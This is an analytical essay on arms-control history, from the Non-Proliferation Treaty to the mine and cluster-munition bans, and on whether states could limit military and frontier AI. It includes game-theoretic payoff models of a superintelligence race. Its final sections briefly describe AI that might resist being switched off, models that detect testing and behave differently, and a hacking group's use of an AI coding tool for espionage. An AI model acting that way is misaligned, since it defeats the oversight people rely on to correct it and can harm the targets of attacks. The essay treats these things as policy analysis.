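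The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The five nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but set no date.

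Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to explain why the country leading an arms race might offer a follower technology instead of money. If the follower stops its own research in return for payments, it falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither so small that the follower would rather race nor so large that the leader has no reason to share.

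That arrangement is risky when the technology is nuclear, because a country that learns to run reactors and handle uranium also gets closer to a bomb. The evidence on the treaty's effects is mixed. Several statistical studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of them also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. That finding is hard to interpret, because countries that did not want the bomb had less reason to stay out of the treaty.

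The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that there was a bargain. The United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and it helped some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that other governments would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help, whatever the United States intended. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving assistance.

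American protection also made the bomb less necessary for some countries that could have built it, such as West Germany and Japan. Countries that felt they had to rely on themselves were harder to restrain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The treaty's signatories are the best place to look for a state that gave up a weapon it considered vital while it could still build one and still faced a dangerous rival. Sweden comes close. It had a serious bomb project, lay near the Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance, yet it dropped the project in the 1960s and signed the treaty in 1968. But Swedish politicians had argued about the bomb for a decade, and many officers had come to prefer spending the money on aircraft, so Sweden probably no longer regarded the bomb as vital when it signed.

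Ukraine's experience may make other countries less willing to give up nuclear weapons. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it could not launch, in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

### Leaving the treaties on mines and cluster bombs

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Members have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, according to the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Even the United States largely stopped using them. A 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over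 a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later.

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its deputy defence minister, Karolis Aleksa, said that Russia used every instrument available in a conventional war and that cluster munitions would help Lithuania defend itself against "large-area targets", AFP reported in *Lithuania quits treaty banning cluster bombs despite outrage* (2025). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

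Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty too. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), they wrote that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown since they ratified the treaty, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

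Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the governments were mainly trying to show their resolve, and that mines might do more harm to their own citizens than to an invader. The first point has some support, since Lithuania's defence minister called the country's departure from the cluster munitions convention a "strategic message". But the military case for mines had become stronger since the 1990s, because Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to manufacture mines again, which suggests that they want to do more than show resolve.

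Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and in December the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. The United States is not a member of the treaty. The Biden administration had promised Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024, and in December 2025 Secretary of Defense Hegseth lifted the geographic restrictions on American use of the mines.

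Russia had never joined either treaty, so none of this was a response to a rival's cheating. The countries most afraid of Russia had accepted a limit that did not bind it, and they did so when it looked less dangerous. The Baltic states joined the Mine Ban Treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. They fit Gray's paradox because they accepted the limit when they had little need of mines and dropped it when they thought they might have to fight.

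Most members have stayed, leaving 162 parties, according to a UN report summarised in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but about half were in Myanmar and Syria, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The five departures did not cause that rise. Their effect will depend on whether those countries lay mines and whether other governments treat leaving as normal.

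### What the lasting limits have in common

Some of these limits lasted, perhaps because the weapon had little military value, the rule was simple, governments acted before armies relied on the weapon, or other states could see a breach.

| Limit | Little military value? | Simple rule? | Early? | Visible breaches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Nobody knew | No | Yes | Yes | Failed in 1915 |
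| Bombing undefended cities, 1907 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed in both world wars |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | No | Clear but dangerous to obey | No | Yes | Failed in both world wars |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | No, but underground tests were a substitute | Yes | No | Yes | Held; testing moved underground |
| Who may have nuclear weapons, 1968 | No, but allies could offer protection | Yes | For most members | With inspectors | Mostly held |
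| Biological weapons, 1972 | Fairly little | Yes | No | No | Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Some | Yes | No | With inspectors | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Just | Only in use | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | It seemed so | Mostly | No | Mostly in use | Held until five states left |

Low military value is only part of the explanation. CNAS warns against concluding that states can ban only useless weapons, and gas was banned even though it was useful. Open-air tests and nuclear weapons were valuable too, but the governments that gave them up usually had another way to get much of the same benefit, such as testing underground or relying on an ally. There was no such substitute for submarines and bombers.

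Simple rules have a better record than complicated ones, although some only look simple. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", but its definitions exclude anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. CNAS thinks this approach is sensible, because the absolute wording stigmatizes the weapon while the exceptions make the treaty acceptable. The approach works less well for a new weapon, because nobody yet knows which exceptions will matter.

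When governments act early, no army has to give up something it relies on, which helped them agree to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases off the moon. But they may regulate the wrong thing, as they did with gas, or be reluctant to give up a weapon before they know what it can do.

The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning failed even though everyone could see when it was broken. Seeing a breach helps only if the other side can respond in a way that hurts the violator. The biological weapons ban shows that states can cheat when breaches are hard to see, although the ban on blinding laser weapons has lasted without inspections.

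These cases are weak evidence for a general law. Scholars of arms control mostly study weapons that governments at least proposed to limit, which leaves out the many that nobody tried to limit. Their histories can help us guess why one agreement outlasted another, but not how often states will limit a weapon with particular features. The cases are also not independent. The campaign against mines helped to produce the ban on cluster munitions, and the bans on gas and germ weapons both stem from an ancient dislike of poison.

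The features also tend to occur together. Blinding lasers had little military value, a simple rule and an early ban, so we cannot tell from their history which of the three made the ban succeed. Hindsight also distorts judgements of military value. In 1997 many governments thought they could do without anti-personnel mines. If Russia had not invaded Ukraine, the mine ban treaty would probably still look like proof that mines had little value.

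Such cases are more useful for refuting simple claims than for making predictions. The submarine rule shows that states may break a rule even when others can see the breach, and the test ban shows that states can limit something they value. Neither is enough to estimate how likely the next limit is to last.

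## Which AI capabilities do governments refuse to limit?

What governments did and said about AI in 2025 and 2026 is more direct evidence of which parts of AI they will agree to limit than the history of treaties on ships, missiles and mines, which cannot settle the question. Russia and the United States openly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. On most other military uses of AI, nobody has made governments a serious offer, so it is harder to tell what they would refuse.

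### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI could bring wealth as well as military power, and investors reacted sharply when the American lead seemed to shrink. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the American chip designer Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. Dodge and Hochberg call this the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Six days earlier, President Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, though spending has lagged well behind the plan.

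The Trump administration has rejected most limits on the AI industry. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In May the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

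These officials rejected global regulators and restrictions on American companies, but they did not say whether Washington would accept a ceiling on training runs if China provably kept to the same one. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the administration's AI Action Plan mentions China only twice. The plan would probably mention China more often if fear of Chinese cheating were the main reason for refusing limits. But Vance's warning that a pause would leave Americans at China's mercy supports that explanation.

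China talks more about governing AI, but it has not offered to limit its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation, shared technology and common frameworks. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules and as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models. A country that is behind also has an interest in sharing technology, as many countries without nuclear weapons did in 1968.

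### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months matters more if the leader can use its AI to build the next model faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

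The estimate covers one developer and tasks with clear goals, so it does not show that a lead will last. If competitors get the same help from their own models, everyone speeds up and the gaps between them may stay the same.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is a small example of the transparency–security trade-off. METR could see the evidence because Anthropic trusted it to keep the details private. An American company would not trust a Chinese inspector to do the same, nor would a Chinese company trust an American one.

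The redaction shows what a company thinks is valuable, but its government may disagree. Neither the American nor the Chinese plan of July 2025 proposed any limit on using AI for AI research. Such a limit would also be hard to define, because the same model can help one engineer write a payroll program and another write the code for a training run.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations let a state steal secrets or damage machinery without sending anyone across a border, and AI now does much of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Dodge and Hochberg report that roughly four of the attacks succeeded.

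In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that a single company can now generate more offensive cyber power than any state. Their conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model first. A government that limited this capability would be less able to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

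States have accepted some limits on what their hackers do, but not on the tools they use. In 2015 UN members endorsed voluntary norms for cyber operations, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The same year, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. American officials have since accused China of breaking that promise and of hiding in the networks of American power and water companies, which China denies.

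Russia has long proposed a binding UN treaty on what it calls information security. The United States has opposed one, arguing that existing law and voluntary norms are enough. Russia makes much the same argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons, so its support for binding law seems to depend on the weapon. Western critics suspect that Moscow mainly wants a cyber treaty to legitimise state control over what people read online.

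### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces use AI to sort satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, and to suggest targets. They value it mainly for its speed, since an army that finds an enemy gun an hour sooner may destroy it before it moves. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become "intelligent".

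Arms control talks have hardly addressed the use of AI in intelligence analysis. To check a limit on it, inspectors would need to see the software and probably some of the secret material it analyzes. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement covers only the decision to begin a major operation.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave most of this software out as well. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted a definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) that covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A program that picks targets for an officer to approve falls outside the definition, even if the officer has only a few seconds to consider each one. If states banned autonomous weapons, they could therefore shift the competition to programs like these.

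American officials have resisted limits on military AI even when an American supplier set them. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on contracts that allowed any lawful use of the models it bought. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and objected to a company deciding what the military could do. The dispute shows that officials wanted to avoid restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted autonomous weapons.

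### Why armies want autonomous weapons

Russia and Ukraine both have a strong reason to build drones that can recognise a tank and finish the attack alone. Jamming is common in their war, and a soldier who pilots a drone by radio loses control of it when the enemy jams the signal. An autonomous drone will keep going, and one soldier can launch many of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses the war to illustrate competitive pressure, since both countries rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats were discussing limits.

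People disagree about how far autonomous weapons have spread. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, treats them as already in use and spreading fast. It wants a treaty because the person who launches such a weapon probably will not know exactly who or what it will strike. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) think that armed drones have struck targets on their own in a few cases, but that no army has widely deployed drones that do this. If the activists are right, states still have some time to agree on rules before armies come to rely on these weapons.

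### The road to Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, including the ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any single state can block a proposal. Supporters of a new protocol therefore needed consent from Russia and the United States even to begin negotiating one, although neither country would have had to join it.

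In 2023 the parties told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group could not decide whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states thought its draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

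The experts agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and calls for human judgement and control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate said the final version had dropped the requirements in earlier drafts that these weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable. A strict predictability rule would probably have been hardest to meet for weapons that rely on machine learning.

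Delegates then set out what they wanted from the November conference. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their positions:

- **Russia** saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that humans should control them, but wanted each state to decide how.
- **The United States** wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about what each state does in practice. It did not rule out an instrument.
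- **China** supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 it had backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but with a definition so narrow that few real weapons would meet it.
- **India** wanted discussions to continue, and warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research.

The best practical argument for going slowly came from Singapore's delegate, who said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons refused to join. Brazil, Mexico and many others thought governments had talked long enough.

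In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not list any weapons or uses to ban. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, allowed an extra year for the talks in his own draft (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

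### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union, speak, and it blocked the agenda. It had used the same issue to force the convention's 2024 meeting into informal mode, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). In September its delegate had complained of "politicized" accusations by observers in 2022 and 2023, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Those accusations were presumably about the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia's obstruction on the first day may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

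By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so fewer probably support it firmly. Fifty states, including France and Germany but not Britain, backed an Irish-led statement in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

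The changes to the text show what the majority gave up to win consensus.

| Date | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 mandate | "consider and formulate, by consensus" | "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 23 October 2026 | Negotiate | A "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
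| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

A protocol to the convention is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" could be a non-binding political declaration. "Prohibitions and restrictions" would have committed the experts to writing rules that forbid something. "Negotiate" suggests bargaining towards an agreement, while "elaborate" could mean more study. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning both terms were gone. Its chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions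 to accept negotiations of any kind.

This account of the last two days comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot easily check the details. The Associated Press story on ABC News confirms the final wording and the 2028 date.

The expert group now has two years to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The new mandate is some progress, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the text in the expert group or, later, its adoption as a protocol.

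Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would avoid the veto but might lose the states that matter most. Russia says discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. It also voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) rejects the second resolution's goal as "unacceptable".

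### Refusal in principle, or no real offer?

Russia's position on autonomous weapons is the clearest refusal in principle. Its delegate argued in September that existing law was enough and that the weapons had advantages. The delegate did not argue that other states would cheat or that a ban could not be verified, so better verification would probably not change Russia's mind. However, governments do not always give their real reasons, and Russia could raise verification later if its other arguments failed.

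The American position is less absolute. The United States favoured voluntary norms in November, but in September its delegate discussed the work an instrument would require. Løvold attributes specific objections in the final hours only to Russia. Because Russia's veto meant the United States never had to choose, we cannot tell whether it would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

Earlier drafts of the experts' report had contained clearer prohibitions, but in November states were deciding only whether to open negotiations. The seven countries' proposal left the rules to the negotiators, so neither government had to decide then on a specific limit that others could check. A state that refuses open-ended negotiations because it fears where they will lead might still accept a narrow limit, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

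Neither the United States nor China has had to answer a serious, detailed offer to limit frontier AI, AI research or targeting. Such an offer would name the activity, apply the same limit to both sides and explain how each would check the other. The government making it would also have to be willing to accept it, unlike Nixon, who offered the Soviets a ban on MIRVs that he would not have accepted himself.

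Both governments have had plenty of chances to propose a ceiling on frontier AI, and neither has. That is still some evidence of what they want, but each may have kept quiet because it expected the other to refuse or did not want to look eager. Their silence is therefore much weaker evidence than Russia's objections in Geneva.

### Is the whole industrial base off limits?

Dodge and Hochberg doubt that anyone could make an offer that others could check. They see the core of the competition as the whole industrial base behind AI, including chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. They call arms control for AI a "category error" because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory".

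They also think China has two reasons to favour an agreement. It could cheat while American courts made American companies comply, and it is behind in both models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They propose going as fast as possible and denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea what those countries need to compete. Export controls would cover chips, chip-making tools, designs, software, remote access to American computers and the movement of skilled people.

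This policy's great advantage over a treaty is that it does not need China's agreement. The United States and its allies control several steps in making advanced chips, and they can refuse to sell. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of their chipmaking advantages at five to ten years, and think good enforcement could achieve ten.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence shows how hard enforcement is. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to reach restricted chips through cloud services, which rent out computers remotely. Dodge and Hochberg take such leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement on AI, but the leaks are also evidence against export controls.

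Checking a ceiling on computing power might be harder than denying China chips. To deny chips, Washington mainly has to watch a few manufacturers and their customers, but to check a ceiling it would have to find the chips already in China, including those that Chinese factories make. Still, large data centres are buildings that use a great deal of power, and the chips inside them are physical objects, so Dodge and Hochberg seem to go too far when they write that computing time, models, talent and electricity are all beyond inspection.

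Export controls also do not settle what happens when the American advantage in chips ends. The Soviet Union began to catch up with the United States on MIRVs within a few years. If the American lead in chips will last ten years at most, Washington has more bargaining power now than it will have later. It could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement on limits it could check. Dodge and Hochberg would reject that bargain because they expect China to take the chips and break the limits.

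The article discloses that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of its section on the state of AI, including the "category error" passage, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation with the model. This does not make the argument wrong, but the section's account of events is a second-hand summary by writers who favour export controls.

The argument is stronger against a treaty that limits AI as a whole than against rules for particular uses. Chemistry is also a general-purpose science, and governments banned chemical weapons without banning chemistry. They also banned blinding lasers but not other military lasers. A rule that a human must approve each strike would likewise limit one use of AI, without requiring anyone to count models or chips.

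Dodge and Hochberg could reply, often correctly, that outsiders cannot tell whether a human approved a strike. A drone's software may leave no trace that an enemy can examine, unlike nerve gas, which inspectors can test for in a sample. So rules about how armies use AI may depend more on each side's own interest in restraint than on inspection, as the ban on blinding lasers seems to. Some governments may have such an interest, because a weapon that picks its own targets can hit the wrong ones.

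## Could states agree to limit the most powerful AI itself?

Unlike a battleship or a nuclear missile, an AI far more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never chose and stop them from switching it off, which researchers call loss of control. A drone that picks the wrong target might kill its own side's soldiers, but losing control of a superintelligence could endanger every country, including the one that built it. A government that took this danger seriously would have a reason to hold back even from a race it expected to win.

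*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI may be hard to control. A model's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well, not from engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

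Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Rendall and colleagues cite a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

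### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. At most one country can come first, and it might not be the United States.

AI could lead to war in several ways. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weak nuclear state might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a fight. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet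 missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing implies a danger of war. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other state, as advocates of racing say, a rival has strong reason to stop the project by force. The rival might hold back if it did not recognise the threat, but then there would be no race to win. It might also hold back if the project were secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or it might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be dangerously close.

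They make a similar argument about loss of control. An AI that improved slowly would give other countries time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Fast improvement also leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control the system, and a race tempts them to skip that work. Even if the engineers kept control, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any army could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

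This argument works only against people who think superintelligence would arrive suddenly and decide everything. It gives a government little reason to give up AI that helps its economy grow or makes its army somewhat better. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence.

### A worked example

How dangerous must superintelligence be before two rivals would rather stop? The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose one state leads and would win 70 per cent of races. Each state values mutual restraint at 0, winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which hits both states. The leader can then expect:

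- **If both race:** (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) − 100*p* = 4 − 104*p*
- **If only the leader races:** (1 − *p*) × 10 − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- **If only the laggard races:** (1 − *p*) × (−10) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*

| Who races? | Leader's result at 2% risk | At 6% risk | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1.9 | −2.2 | −16.8 |
| Leader only | 7.8 | 3.4 | −12 |
| Laggard only | −11.8 | −15.4 | −28 |

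At a 2 per cent risk, the leader prefers a race to a pact, as it does at any risk below about 3.8 per cent, where 4 − 104*p* is above zero. At 6 per cent it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but it would do better still by racing while the laggard held back. This prisoner's dilemma lasts until the risk reaches about 9.1 per cent, where 10 − 110*p* falls to zero. Above that, neither state wants to build superintelligence if the other will not, so they face a trust dilemma.

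The laggard, by contrast, would always prefer a pact to a mutual race. It would win only 30 per cent of races, so a mutual race is worth −4 − 96*p* to it, which is below zero at any risk. But racing alone is worth as much to the laggard as to the leader, so it would break the pact whenever the risk was below 9.1 per cent. Its support for a pact is therefore poor evidence that it would keep one.

Even in a trust dilemma, the leader needs some confidence that the laggard will hold back. At a 20 per cent risk, the leader loses 28 if it holds back and the laggard races. If the leader races, it loses 12 when the laggard holds back and 16.8 when the laggard races too. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the leader thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that the laggard will do the same. At a 10 per cent risk, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure.

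Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on a superintelligence pact could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because both sides have so much to lose from a race. In their payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. So a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Their conclusion is right when the danger is obvious to both sides. But if a state thinks racing alone would be almost as good as mutual restraint, the game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and the checks would have to be very good.

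### Changing the numbers

The trust dilemma begins when the risk of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the catastrophe. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be or on the odds of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this point against people who say that losing to China would be too terrible to risk a treaty.

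| Change to the example | Leader prefers a race below | Trust dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Catastrophe is −1,000 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Catastrophe is −10, no worse than losing | 29% | 50% |
| Losing is −50 | Never | 9.1% |
| Leader wins 90% of races | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Each side wins half of races | Never | 9.1% |

The third row describes a government that sees no difference between defeat and extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, such a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. Since it considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. A pact could change its mind by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence.

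The worse defeat would be, the more proof a government will demand that its rival will cooperate, an effect the essay leaves out. If losing is worth −50 instead of −10 and the risk is 20 per cent, the leader in the example needs to be 74 per cent sure that the laggard will cooperate, up from 48 per cent. Fear of defeat still does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

The example also assumes that one country building alone runs the same risk as two countries racing, but a country with no rival could take more care. Suppose it thinks the risk would be 15 per cent in a race but only 5 per cent if it built alone. It would prefer a pact to a race, but it would do better still by breaking the pact, because building alone would be worth 4.5. The two states would again face a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risk in a race is well above the 9.1 per cent line. To reach a trust dilemma,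 leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous even when its builder is careful.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for racing in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether superintelligence would share its makers' goals.

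### Would states race even if they knew the danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models a milder kind of restraint. In the model, someone is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Two equal countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster, riskier one.

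Suppose coming first is worth 20 more than coming second, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Speeding up is then worth 0.3 × 20, or 6. If the expected harm to each country from the extra danger is less than 6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 6, a steady pace by both becomes stable. If the countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off and the steady pace brings greater benefits in the meantime. Governments may therefore find it harder to agree the closer they think AGI is. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

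The economist David Tan is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He argues that a catastrophe caused by either country would hit both, so a country would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival caused the disaster, and this harm doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy AGI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. The worse the possible catastrophe, the larger this region becomes. He also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a simpler version of the argument, in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of their rival getting it first.

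The same cancellation occurs in the worked example. If the laggard races, a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe takes 20 off the leader's result whether or not the leader races too. The remaining difference is between competing and giving up, and it always favours competing. But if the laggard holds back, the 20 does not cancel, because the leader can avoid it by also holding back, so that nobody builds superintelligence.

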